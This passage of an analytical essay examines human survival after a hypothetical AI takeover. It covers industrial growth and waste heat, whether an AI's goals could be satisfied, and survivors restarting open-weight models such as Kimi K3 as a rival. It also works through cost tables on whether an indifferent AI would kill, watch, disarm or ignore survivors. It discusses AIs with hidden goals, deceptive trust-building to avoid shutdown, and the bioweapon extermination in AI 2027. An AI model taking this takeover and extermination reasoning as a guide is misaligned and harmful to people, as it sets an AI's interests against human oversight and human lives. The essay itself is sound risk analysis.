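An industry run by AI could grow much faster. The most concrete estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it makes all its own inputs. Binder found that if robots did all the work, output could double roughly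 every year with 2017 production methods. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, it would still double in well under two years.

Today's economy grows slowly because nobody can manufacture workers. Extra factories would have no one to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Once robots can build robots, an economy can put nearly all its output into growth.

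Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If total energy use kept pace, and each later doubling took between one and two years, waste heat would reach 10% of absorbed sunlight 13 to 20 years after the build-out began. A takeover that destroyed three-quarters of the world's industry would delay this by two doublings.

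Binder's estimate is for an economy that people still own, and an AI takeover could speed up growth in some ways and slow it in others. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months. An indifferent AI has no reason to make anything for people, so it could reinvest more and grow its economy faster. But Binder also argues that a few tasks robots can't do would hardly matter, since people freed from other work could do them. If one task in twenty still needed humans, output could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. An AI that had killed most of its human workforce would not have these spare workers, so its economy might grow more slowly at first than Binder's tables imply.

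*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that growth will speed up. Doubling the industry that makes AIs and robots means twice as many factories and twice as many AIs to improve them, so output should more than double. The paper predicts that this will continue until natural resources run short.

No comparable calculation supports a doubling time of one month. Duckweed can double its mass in a few days using only sunlight and what it absorbs from a pond, so physics does not rule out machinery that copies itself that quickly. But nobody has designed any, and forecasters who use such a figure assume that AI invents very different ways of making things. The table applies the delay formula to a range of speeds.

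| Doubling time | Basis | Delay from twice the tolerance | From ten times | From a hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 years | World energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025 (Energy Institute) | 41 years | 136 years | 272 years |
| 2 years | Automated economy that avoids fossil fuels (Binder) | 2 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | Automated economy using 2017 methods (Binder) | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
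| 1 month | Illustration | 1 month | about 3 months | about 7 months |

People have adapted to change in a world like the one in the top row, where a community that can endure ten times as much disruption has several generations to work out what to do next. If industry doubles every year, the same community has a few years.

If growth speeds up, adaptation adds even less time than the initial doubling time suggests, because that time comes at the end, when the industry is doubling fastest. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Going from 7 °C to 54 °C of warming would then take about four months instead of 3.3 years.

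### Physical limits come too late

Physical limits must eventually stop growth on Earth, but most of them would do so only after the planet had become uninhabitable, which would be too late for survivors.

Fuel is the clearest example of a resource that would run out too late to prevent the damage. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater, which fusion reactors could burn, holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. At today's rate of use, it would last 25 billion years. If use doubled every year, it would last 34 years, but waste heat would boil the oceans in less than half that time. Minerals look no more likely to limit growth in time. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after output has grown severalfold, but finds enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so higher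 costs would barely slow growth.

Heat might stop the AI sooner, because hot surroundings make computers harder to cool. An AI that plans ahead could decide to limit the Earth's temperature to protect its own machines. But electronics can run at temperatures that would kill a person, and an AI doesn't need rain or fertile soil, so a climate that suited its machines would probably not suit the crops people need.

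### An AI that has had enough

Growth could also stop because the AI gets everything it wants. According to *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it is quite plausible that the unintended motives of AI systems will take few resources to satisfy. The main example is an AI that wants a high score for its work, which its developers could give it. The post compares this desire to hunger, which a good person can feel, but which can drive almost anyone to steal if they have no other way to eat.

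The post is about keeping AIs cooperative while they are too weak to take over, and it says its method stops being reliable once they are vastly more powerful than humanity. But it also suggests that a takeover might not lead to endless growth, because an AI might seize power only to guarantee its high scores.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even this AI would probably keep going. An AI that wanted only high scores could go on building defences around its scoring system, much as Bostrom's AI keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. If it also had other goals, one insatiable goal would be enough to stop it from ever being satisfied. *Can the AI be satisfied* compares this with people, whose desire for oxygen is easily met, though their desire to improve the world is hard to satisfy. An AI whose goals have a limit might still use a whole solar system before reaching it.

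*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers an AI that is too lazy to do more. They point out that a lazy person might still build a hard-working servant to do everything for them, and that a lazy AI could do the same. They predict that training an AI to avoid excess effort would produce only a superficial change that would not last as the AI became superintelligent. This is a judgement about how minds tend to work, and they offer no experiment to support it. Still, an AI that had just taken over the world would already have shown that it was willing to make a considerable effort.

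These arguments make it unlikely that a fully indifferent AI would stop by itself, but they depend heavily on that indifference. When an AI has already counted its paperclips a million times, one more count is worth almost nothing to it. It still goes ahead because the people it would harm are worth exactly nothing to it. If it cared about them even slightly, that could easily outweigh the value of another count. So the closer an AI is to being satisfied, the less it would have to care about people to leave them alone. An AI whose goals have no limit gains more from each extra resource and would need a stronger reason to hold back.

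### Moving into space

Almost all the energy and material in the solar system is beyond Earth, so the AI might move its industry there. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. If SpaceX's Starship rocket stays on track, data centres in orbit could cost no more than those on Earth within three to five years. Even without transformative AI, much or most of the new computing capacity built during the 2030s could be in space.

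However, an AI can use both Earth and space, as Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The factories on the ground that made its first rockets, panels and chips would be doubling too. In the slower of Forethought's two scenarios, companies put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit during 2031, while forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2030.

Survivors' prospects depend on how much industry remains on Earth and whether it keeps growing. Suppose the AI always keeps 1% of its industry on Earth and 99% in space. The Earth then has a hundredth of the industry it would otherwise have. By the delay formula, this delays the damage by log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, which is less than seven years if industry doubles every year. People would be much safer if the AI stopped expanding on Earth, even if a far larger share of its industry stayed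 there.

Growth in space could eventually harm them too. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the Sun's total output is about 44 doublings above present human energy use. An AI that surrounded the Sun evenly with collectors would block a tenth of the Earth's sunlight after about 41 doublings. That would cool the planet by 7 or 8 °C before any feedbacks, and further doublings would freeze it. Any industry that doubles more often than about every seven years would reach that point within the 300 years of Greenblatt's standard.

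An AI that built a shell of collectors around the Sun could easily leave a gap to keep the Earth lit, since the Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. But a strictly indifferent AI would not give up even that much without a reason. Commenting on Soares's post, Paul Christiano thought that pollution from rapid industrial growth was a more plausible and much more important danger than the shell. The pollution would also come decades sooner if industry doubled every year.

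Soares's argument that the AI would burn the biosphere for fuel depends even more on strict indifference. Soares says that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there, but warns that this figure is from memory. If it is right, burning a forest gives the AI no more energy than collecting sunlight there for ten days. An AI that gives the forest and its people no weight would still want that energy, but almost any reason to keep them would outweigh the gain.

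### Deciding to spare the Earth

An AI could also stop expanding on Earth because it had some reason to keep people alive. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industrial expansion would kill everyone if a dominant AI had no such reason. But he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion after a takeover at only about 15%, mainly because he thinks AIs will probably have some small motive to spare people and would give up very little by doing so. He and Soares therefore disagree much more about whether the AI would be completely indifferent than about what industry would do to the Earth.

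An AI with a motive to spare people might still destroy the places where they live. Greenblatt points out that if the motive were very weak, the AI might boil the oceans and keep a few people alive in a shelter. People on remote islands and in mountain valleys would then survive only if the AI collected them first, and their skill at living off the land would not help them.

### What delay is worth

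If none of these things stops the growth, adaptability only delays death. The delay still has value, because people live through it. The additional years of life come to

*N* × *T* × log₂(*k*),

where *N* is the number of survivors. Take the 820,000 people left by the disease that Vermeer imagined. If they could endure ten times as much disruption and industry doubled every year, they would gain about 2.7 million years of life between them, equal to some 34,000 lifetimes of 80 years. A planner who can't change how the story ends can still do a great deal of good by increasing *N*.

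Delay also leaves time for the expansion to stop for an unrelated reason. If the chance of that is 2% each year, a delay of 136 years gives a 94% chance that the expansion stops in time. A delay of 3.3 years gives about a 6% chance, and a delay of three months gives about 0.5%.

Those figures assume that the chance of the AI stopping depends on how much time passes, but some of that chance would depend on how many times its industry doubles. An AI that doubles its industry every month would also satisfy its goals, use up the best sites and move into space sooner. If each doubling brings a 5% chance that it stops expanding on Earth, then 3.3 doublings give survivors about a 16% chance that it stops, whether those doublings take three months or a century. Forecasters who hope that the AI will change course can therefore give adaptability some weight even if growth is very fast.

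Hopes that depend on what people do are different, because people would work no faster than they do now. Children take years to grow up, and a small community needs years to restore a power station or a workshop. If the AI's industry doubles every month, even very adaptable survivors would probably not have time to rebuild much. If it doubles every few decades, they could rebuild much more, and the AI might then have a reason to pay attention to them.

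## Judging whether survivors would threaten the AI

If the Earth stays habitable, survivors have time to rebuild, but the AI might then decide they are worth removing. That would depend largely on how much harm they could do to it. Villagers with rifles might shoot down a drone or cut a power line. A group with a few racks of computer chips and a saved copy of a powerful AI model might eventually do far more, even if it were smaller, so the AI could have reason to fear that group but not the villagers.

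### Attacking the AI and building a rival

For the AI to kill the villagers because they might attack it, four things have to be true:

1. Some survivors want to fight it.
2. They can reach something it needs and damage it.
3. The damage would be big enough for the AI to care about.
4. Killing them is a better response than guarding against them.

This argument fails at the third step if the AI is dominant. By definition, unaided humans can't endanger its position, and its industry may still be growing beyond Earth. If that industry doubles every year, a power station that supplies 0.1% of its energy today will supply about a millionth of it in ten years. Saboteurs who blow up one such station a year would therefore do less harm each time.

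The argument about a rival AI goes differently. Soares put it briefly in *But why would the AI kill us?*: people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and although humanity alone might stand no chance against the first, the second could be a problem for it. Spelled out, the premises are:

1. Survivors could get a second powerful AI running.
2. It could become strong enough to take something important from the first.
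3. The first AI could not count on noticing and stopping it in time.
4. Killing the survivors costs the AI less than the alternatives.

Soares defends the fourth premise by asking, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Soares argues that killing people would be easier for the AI than monitoring them all or making all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand any superintelligence they might build.

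Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument in *Can the AI be satisfied*. They point out that an AI content with one solar system or one galaxy could still see people as a source of threats, especially if they might build a superintelligence that wanted the same resources. Survivors may have their best chance of living alongside an AI with limited wants, because it has less reason to use up the Earth, but it can still lose what it has. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their online supplement, however, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth for its resources.

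The rival argument is stronger than the argument about sabotage because it doesn't require people to match the AI themselves. The builders of a superintelligence can be far less capable than the thing they build, as the first takeover would already have proved. The AI also has more to lose. Suppose survivors have a probability *p* of causing a loss, and the loss would be a fraction *f* of everything the AI controls. Then

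expected loss = *p* × *f*.

If saboteurs are certain to destroy a power station worth a millionth of the AI's assets, the expected loss is one millionth of those assets. A one-in-a-million chance that a rival takes everything gives the same expected loss. As the AI's industry grows, the fraction of its assets at stake, *f*, shrinks for the saboteurs but not for the rival.

The argument is also easy to abuse, since anyone can invent a small probability and multiply it by everything the AI owns. Whether *p* is closer to one in ten or one in a trillion depends on how hard it would be for survivors to get a rival AI running.

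### Restarting a saved model

Survivors would find it extremely hard to build a powerful AI from scratch. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the supply chain for advanced AI chips as one of the most complicated ever created. A few firms, scattered around the world, dominate each step. Much of their knowledge is unwritten. Their engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. If most of those engineers died, the survivors might need generations to make such chips again.

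Survivors who restart an existing model can skip most of this. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without training it.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. Its developers report that it can keep up long engineering projects with minimal human oversight. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), so they would fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a copy kept in a desk could survive a takeover.

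Running K3 is much harder than storing a copy. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. The Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that the hardware would cost about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each piece of text, but all of them have to be in fast memory. Scavenged office computers would be a poor substitute. 爱范儿 calculates that 25 well-equipped Mac minis could just about hold the weights, but the connections between them would be too slow for the model to be very useful.

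The best open model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it is a further-trained version of K3. It should therefore need hardware similar to K3's.

Survivors would have to find the chips, though they wouldn't have to pay for them. Electricity would be easier to get. If a square metre of solar panel supplies 45 watts on average, as in the earlier estimate for covering the land with panels, 1,000 square metres would supply 45 kilowatts. Survivors would need somewhat more than that for cooling, as well as batteries for the night. They could use a small hydroelectric turbine instead.

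They might also be able to hide it. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, so the chips would produce as much heat as 450 people. A single building that hot might stand out in satellite images, but the total wouldn't be unusual for a village. Training a leading model would be much harder to hide, because the largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. One that drew 450 megawatts would produce 10,000 times as much heat as the chips, and an AI that was watching at all would see it.

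The chips themselves are the scarcest item. An AI that wants computing power would probably seize every large data centre for its own use, which would disarm the survivors without any plan to do so. Whatever it missed would wear out. AI Impacts gives the lifetime of AI chips as about five to seven years. Suppose, as a rough reading of that figure, that half of any working stock fails every six years. A stock of 1,000 would then fall below 64 after

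6 × log₂(1,000/64) ≈ 24 years.

Ten times as many chips would add only 20 years. Unused chips probably last longer, so a sealed store of them could still threaten the AI after the data centres in use had failed.

Survivors would need some people who understand the machines, though perhaps not many, because a model like K3 could help with the work once it was running. An early version of K3 did most of its developers' work on making code run faster on particular chips. It also wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, which would be a useful skill for survivors with a mixture of salvaged parts. In another test, the Chinese journalist 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, K3 designed and verified a prototype AI chip in 48 hours. It designed the chip for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which the industry introduced almost twenty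 years ago. That process is much simpler than today's best, but survivors would still have to build the factory.

Open weights make the first premise of the rival argument much more plausible. Before companies published powerful models, survivors would have needed an industrial civilisation to get one. Now a few dozen chips, a small power plant and a hard drive holding the weights could be enough.

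### A frozen model falls behind

The second premise, that this AI could take something important from the first AI, depends partly on how good the saved model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

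Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, so the private results may be a better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar problem, such as outwitting another AI.

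The gap at takeover would probably be larger than in these figures, which compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the AI that takes over could well be a private model.

More importantly, the gap would keep growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later the same model was 93 days behind. Normally a new open model soon comes out and shortens the gap, but nobody would be publishing new models for the survivors.

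Let *g* be the gap at takeover and *t* the time since then. If the dominant AI improves *v* times as fast as AI did before the takeover, the saved model's lag, measured in years of earlier progress, is

lag = *g* + *v* × *t*.

If *v* is 10, a model that was three months behind at takeover would be about 10.3 years behind a year later, and one that was ten months behind would be about 10.8 years behind. The narrow gap between open and closed models therefore matters only if survivors restart a model within weeks or months. After that, nearly all the lag comes from the AI's progress since takeover. Progress could slow as the AI approaches the limits of what is possible, which would give an old model a better chance, but the first AI would still have far more chips to run on.

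An old model could try to improve itself, but only with the survivors' few chips. It might do better at sabotage, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Even so, an AI that can't protect itself from a model years behind it isn't dominant in any useful sense. The old model would probably be most dangerous if it sped up human recovery by helping survivors repair machines, design chips and eventually train a better model. That would take years, which would give the AI time to notice.

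A rival AI could threaten the dominant AI without being on the survivors' side. Survivors might restart a model and lose control of it, or the model might reach an agreement with the dominant AI. In either case, the survivors would have given the dominant AI a reason to kill them without gaining anything.

### Foragers, a farming town and a region with data centres

What survivors need for a rival varies enormously with how they live.

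| | Foragers | Farming town | Region with working data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A few hundred people on an island | 10,000 people with workshops and a small hydroelectric plant | Several million people with a power grid |
| Direct attack | Almost none | Local sabotage | Could fight a weak AI for territory |
| Restarting a saved model | No | Only with salvaged chips and someone who knows how to use them | Yes, probably many copies |
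| Training a new model | No | No | Possibly, while the chips last |
| Surviving bad harvests and epidemics | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Coping with damage to the environment | Can move, if there is somewhere to go | Can build greenhouses and simple shelters | Can build sealed shelters and make food without farms |

A dominant AI would rarely leave alone the region in the last column, since it could use the region's computers itself. Such a region is more likely to exist if the AI hasn't finished taking control, or if some agreement protects the region.

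The table shows that the engineers and power supplies that make a society likely to last also give the AI more reason to remove it. Foragers are too weak to be worth killing, but the AI could still divert their river or build on their hunting grounds, and they have the fewest ways to cope.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this could work out over the 300 years of Greenblatt's standard. Suppose the AI's damage to the Earth has stopped, and ordinary disasters have a 1% chance each year of wiping out the foragers, a 0.2% chance for the town and a 0.02% chance for the region. Suppose also that the AI never kills the foragers, but each year has a 0.1% chance of destroying the town and a 2% chance of destroying the region. The middle column below assumes the danger from the AI lasts all 300 years, and the last column assumes it ends after ten years because the AI has become too strong to care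 about survivors.

| Group | Chance of lasting 300 years if the AI stays worried | If it stops worrying after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 5% | 5% |
| Farming town | 41% | 54% |
| Region with data centres | 0.2% | 77% |

The town is sturdy enough to survive most disasters and too weak to attract much attention, so it does best if the AI continues to treat survivors as a threat. If the AI stops doing so, the region does best. How far survivors should rebuild therefore depends on whether the AI's vulnerability is temporary. The lag formula suggests that it may be, because a saved model becomes less of a threat with each year that the AI improves. If so, the best plan is to stay inconspicuous at first and rebuild later. But if industry is still growing, its side effects get worse with time, and people who wait too long may no longer have the land or climate they need.

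This gives anyone stocking a refuge a reason to think carefully about computers. Seeds, hand tools and medical books help people survive but are useless for building a superintelligence. A rack of accelerators could be very useful to survivors, but it is also the object an AI would have most reason to find. A Mac mini is a compromise because it can run a much smaller model offline. That model could answer questions about infections or crop diseases but would be of little use in contesting control of the planet.

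### Promises that survivors cannot keep

Survivors might offer never to build another AI, but the first AI might not believe them. Research on why countries go to war helps explain why.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually do better by agreeing to divide them according to their strength. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. Each side knows things about its own strength that it may want to lie about, and a side may be unable to commit to keeping its promises.

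Suppose that Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war over land worth 100, and that the war would cost each country 10. Strongland can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and Weakville can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Any deal that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both. But suppose Weakville is growing and will soon have an even chance of winning. It could then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so it would refuse any deal that left Strongland with more than 60. Strongland gets 70 by attacking now and at most 60 by waiting. Weakville would promise not to ask for more later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

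Recovering survivors are in Weakville's position. They may sincerely promise to leave AI alone, but they can't guarantee that their grandchildren will keep the promise, and each workshop they rebuild makes it easier to break. They also can't easily prove that nobody has hidden a hard drive and a crate of chips.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. The paper is about AI with broadly human abilities, so it applies best to an AI that could still lose. Survivors who rebuilt their armies would still have almost no chance of defeating a dominant AI. Only a rival AI could change the balance of power the way Weakville's growth does.

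People don't have to promise not to build an AI if they are unable to build one. Foragers already can't, and a town could give up the ability by destroying its chips in view of the AI. The AI could also confiscate the chips or wreck the few places that can make new ones, and it would then have much less to gain from killing anyone. Soares's fourth premise therefore needs more support than a comparison between killing everyone and making all the AI's infrastructure impregnable, because the AI also has milder options.

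### An AI still fighting for control

An AI that hasn't secured its position may not know where all the chips are, or may lack the machines to collect them. Survivors with an army could hurt it, even without a superintelligence.

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives several reasons why such an AI might kill on a large scale. Killing many people could make a takeover more likely to succeed. If the AI ends up with less than total dominance, exterminating most of the remaining people could improve its chances of staying in power. The less powerful it is, the larger the share of people it may have to kill to be confident of winning. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from something like a pandemic.

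Christiano similarly distinguishes weak AIs from very powerful ones in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat, or it might have no reliable way to make them harmless except killing them. He thinks a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by killing people for its own safety.

Weakness can also make an AI more careful. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people may help it keep human allies for a while. An early AI also needs people to keep its power stations running, as RAND noted, and to replace its chips, as AI Impacts adds. It could practise doing these jobs itself, but people could detect that more easily than a hidden intention. One reader objected that the essay barely considers how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious ways around the obstacles. For example, the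 AI could keep a small workforce alive and kill everyone else, so its dependence on people protects some of them better than others.

Engineers who run chip factories would be among the people most valuable to an AI at this stage, and also among those most able to help build a rival. Once robots can do their work, the AI no longer has a reason to keep them alive but still has a reason to kill them. Foragers pose less of a threat, though they are never useful enough for the AI to protect.

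Greenblatt estimates that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover has a 5% chance of doing so, counting both the fighting and any later killing to keep power. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. In the survival formula from the start, *r* is then about 0.05 and *s* is 0.15, so the chance of survival is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%. His overall estimate of survival is lower, at 75%, mainly because he also allows for AIs that want to kill people.

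These are rough guesses, and they cover AIs that may care about people a little. But Greenblatt thinks a very small motive to spare people would protect them much less from this danger than from industrial expansion, because an AI would lose little by slowing its factories but might lose everything by sparing a dangerous enemy. Although the estimated chance of extinction is 5%, Greenblatt expects the same causes to kill about a quarter of humanity on average.

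### How *AI 2027* ends

The best-known account of an AI hunting down survivors is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario published as a forecast of how AI might develop. In the "race" ending, one of two, China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the United States refuses to slow down because it thinks it is winning. Each country relies on an AI that secretly has its own goals. The two AIs arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them. Both governments think Consensus-1 will serve their people, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

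By early 2030, robots and factories have filled their special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas for about three months, then finds people too much of an obstacle. It secretly releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

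The story describes one way dispersal could fail. A bunker or submarine may keep out a disease, but it won't stop a machine that is looking for the people inside. The story isn't evidence that an AI would look for them, because the writers could have made Consensus-1 do anything. Their reason for the attack is that people are in the way, but people in submarines are hardly in the way of a factory. The pursuit makes more sense as an attempt to remove a threat, yet Consensus-1 has no rival and everyone in the story knows that humans couldn't resist it.

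Insecurity has the opposite effect earlier in the scenario. The American AI could attempt an open coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it builds trust and influence instead. An AI that is unsure of winning may prefer to wait until it is strong enough to take over without a fight.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the biological attack would not succeed so easily. Buterin objects that only one side in the story has superhuman AI, and considers what would happen if the defenders had it too. This is a good objection to the initial attack, which comes while billions of people still live among advanced technology. It applies less well to people who survive a takeover, because they would need advanced AI to defend themselves, and having it would make them look like a threatening rival to the first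 AI.

### Threats that people live with

Powerful parties often put up with weaker ones that can hurt them. Swimmers stung by jellyfish get out of the water or swim somewhere else. Criminal gangs fight over territory for decades but seldom try to kill every member of a rival gang, because finding new customers is usually easier. A weak opponent also tends to become harder to destroy as its numbers fall, since the easiest targets die first and the others learn to hide.

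On this view, greater ability doesn't make an AI more likely to exterminate people. Its better weapons would make survivors easier to kill, but it could also ignore them more easily because it would have better defences. Similarly, if people invented a device that could kill every jellyfish in the sea, they might use the same technology to protect individual swimmers.

Examples like these are biased, because the species people live with today are the ones they haven't wiped out. People have also destroyed many species without regarding them as a threat. Still, the examples refute the idea that any threat, however small, gives a powerful party sufficient reason to kill.

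Survivors may be less safe if they could run a rival AI. A jellyfish that escapes removal causes about the same amount of trouble each year, but one missed case of smallpox could start a new epidemic. Health workers therefore followed smallpox into some of the poorest and most remote places in the world, until they had contained the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977. A village without computers is more like the jellyfish, while a hidden store of chips, with a saved model and people who can run it, is more like smallpox.

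Health workers ended smallpox without killing patients, by isolating them and vaccinating the people around them. They did this because they cared about the patients and because it worked. An indifferent AI wouldn't care about survivors, but it might still take the survivors' computer chips and leave them alive if protecting itself that way took less effort than killing them.

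## Comparing the cost of killing survivors, watching them and ignoring them

An AI that regards survivors as a threat has at least four ways to respond. It can kill them, or watch them and step in if they try something. It can also take away their chips and power plants but leave the people where they are, or ignore them and accept the risk. Evidence that survivors are dangerous counts only against ignoring them, and only if the danger outweighs the drawbacks of dealing with it.

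Let *p* be the chance that survivors, if ignored, mount a successful challenge, and let *L* be what the AI would lose. Ignoring them costs *p* × *L*. Each of the other options costs

spending + (remaining chance of a challenge) × *L*.

The remaining risk from survivors is never quite zero, because a killing campaign can miss people, guards can overlook something, and a search for chips can leave a crate behind. A fully indifferent AI picks the option with the lowest total cost, and it doesn't count the deaths themselves as a cost of killing.

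Killing is mostly a single expense, while watching goes on indefinitely, so watching might seem bound to cost more in the end. Growth changes this. If the AI's industry doubles every year, whatever it spends on guards now could have become twice as much industry by next year. Measured by the growth the AI gives up, next year's guards therefore cost half as much as this year's. If one year of watching costs *w*, watching forever costs

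*w* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*w*.

At today's doubling time of about 41 years, the same sum comes to about 60*w*. Fast growth is terrible for the survivors' environment, but it greatly reduces the resources needed for permanent guards relative to an immediate killing campaign.

### The dispute over monitoring

Soares claims in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people would be easier than monitoring them, because they would also try to sabotage whatever was watching them.

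Christiano answered that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humans. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year.

Shulman replied to the footnote by arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. The guards could also run the place where the people lived. The AI wouldn't have to invent anything, because the guards would be copies of the impregnable systems it already used everywhere else.

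Rough figures support Shulman on the cost. 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out that the human brain uses only 20 watts. If AI hardware became that efficient, five guards per survivor would use 100 watts, about as much as a resting person gives off as heat. Guarding a million survivors would then take 100 megawatts, less than the largest data centres draw today. Present hardware uses much more power, but even if each survivor had one guard that needed the 45 kilowatts it takes to run Kimi K3, the total would be 45 gigawatts, about 0.2% of the world's energy use. These figures exclude the guards' robot bodies, which would cost extra.

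Christiano's trillionth is harder to reach. At 20 watts each, the guards would use 100 megawatts in total, about five millionths of present energy use. That would be a trillionth of the AI's energy use only if the AI used 10²⁰ watts, some 800 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. An AI confined to the Earth could never use that much, but one that collected a millionth of the Sun's output would have more than enough.

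None of this refutes Soares's claim that killing people would take even fewer resources than watching them. Christiano's figures show that watching them would take almost none of an advanced AI's resources. If Soares is right, a strictly indifferent AI would still kill people to save the difference, however small. Christiano concluded that any slight preference about human survival would outweigh such small amounts, so whether the AI has one matters more than the resources needed to guard people.

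A large AI could justify an enormous campaign to remove a tiny risk. Suppose it controls the Sun's whole output and survivors have a one-in-a-billion chance of taking all of it. The expected loss is about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 20,000 times humanity's present energy use. The AI could hunt down everyone on Earth with far less power than that. Christiano put the chance well below one in a billion, but a campaign that used a gigawatt for a year would still be worth the energy unless the chance was below about three in a billion billion.

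It is hard to believe that any AI could estimate such a probability, or that it would act on every saving of this size. Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing very minor priorities that need very few resources and have nothing to do with their other work. He gives this as one reason an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might never get around to it. The same could be true of an AI with a slight reason to kill them. This favours ignoring people, which is what happens if the AI never considers the question.

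### A million survivors in a thousand groups

Suppose a million survivors live in a thousand groups of a thousand people each. All the figures below are invented, and the unit is a drone-year, which is the resources the AI needs to build and run one drone for a year.

The AI's industry is worth 10 billion drone-years and doubles every year. If the AI ignores the survivors, they have a one-in-a-million chance of taking everything, so the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is 10,000 drone-years. Nine hundred groups of survivors live in the open, and each takes 1 drone-year to find. The other hundred hide in forests and caves, and each takes 100 drone-years to find, so the whole search takes 10,900. Attacking a group after finding it takes 1 more drone-year.

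Watching the survivors takes five drones per group and costs 5,000 in the first year and 10,000 in total. Twenty groups have chips or power plants that matter. The AI spends 500 to locate those sites from the air and 50 to strip each one. Killing or watching the survivors leaves 1% of the original risk, and disarming them leaves 10%.

| Option | Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
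| Kill | 11,900 | 100 | 12,000 |
| Watch | 20,900 | 100 | 21,000 |
| Disarm | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Ignore | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With these figures, the AI takes the chips and leaves nearly everyone alive, even though it cares nothing for them and they pose a real threat. Killing them would be worse for it than doing nothing. Small changes to the assumptions can produce any of the other three answers.

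| Change | Kill | Watch | Disarm | Ignore | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A challenge is ten times less likely to succeed | 11,910 | 20,910 | 1,600 | 1,000 | Ignore |
| A challenge is a hundred times more likely to succeed | 21,900 | 30,900 | 101,500 | 1,000,000 | Kill |
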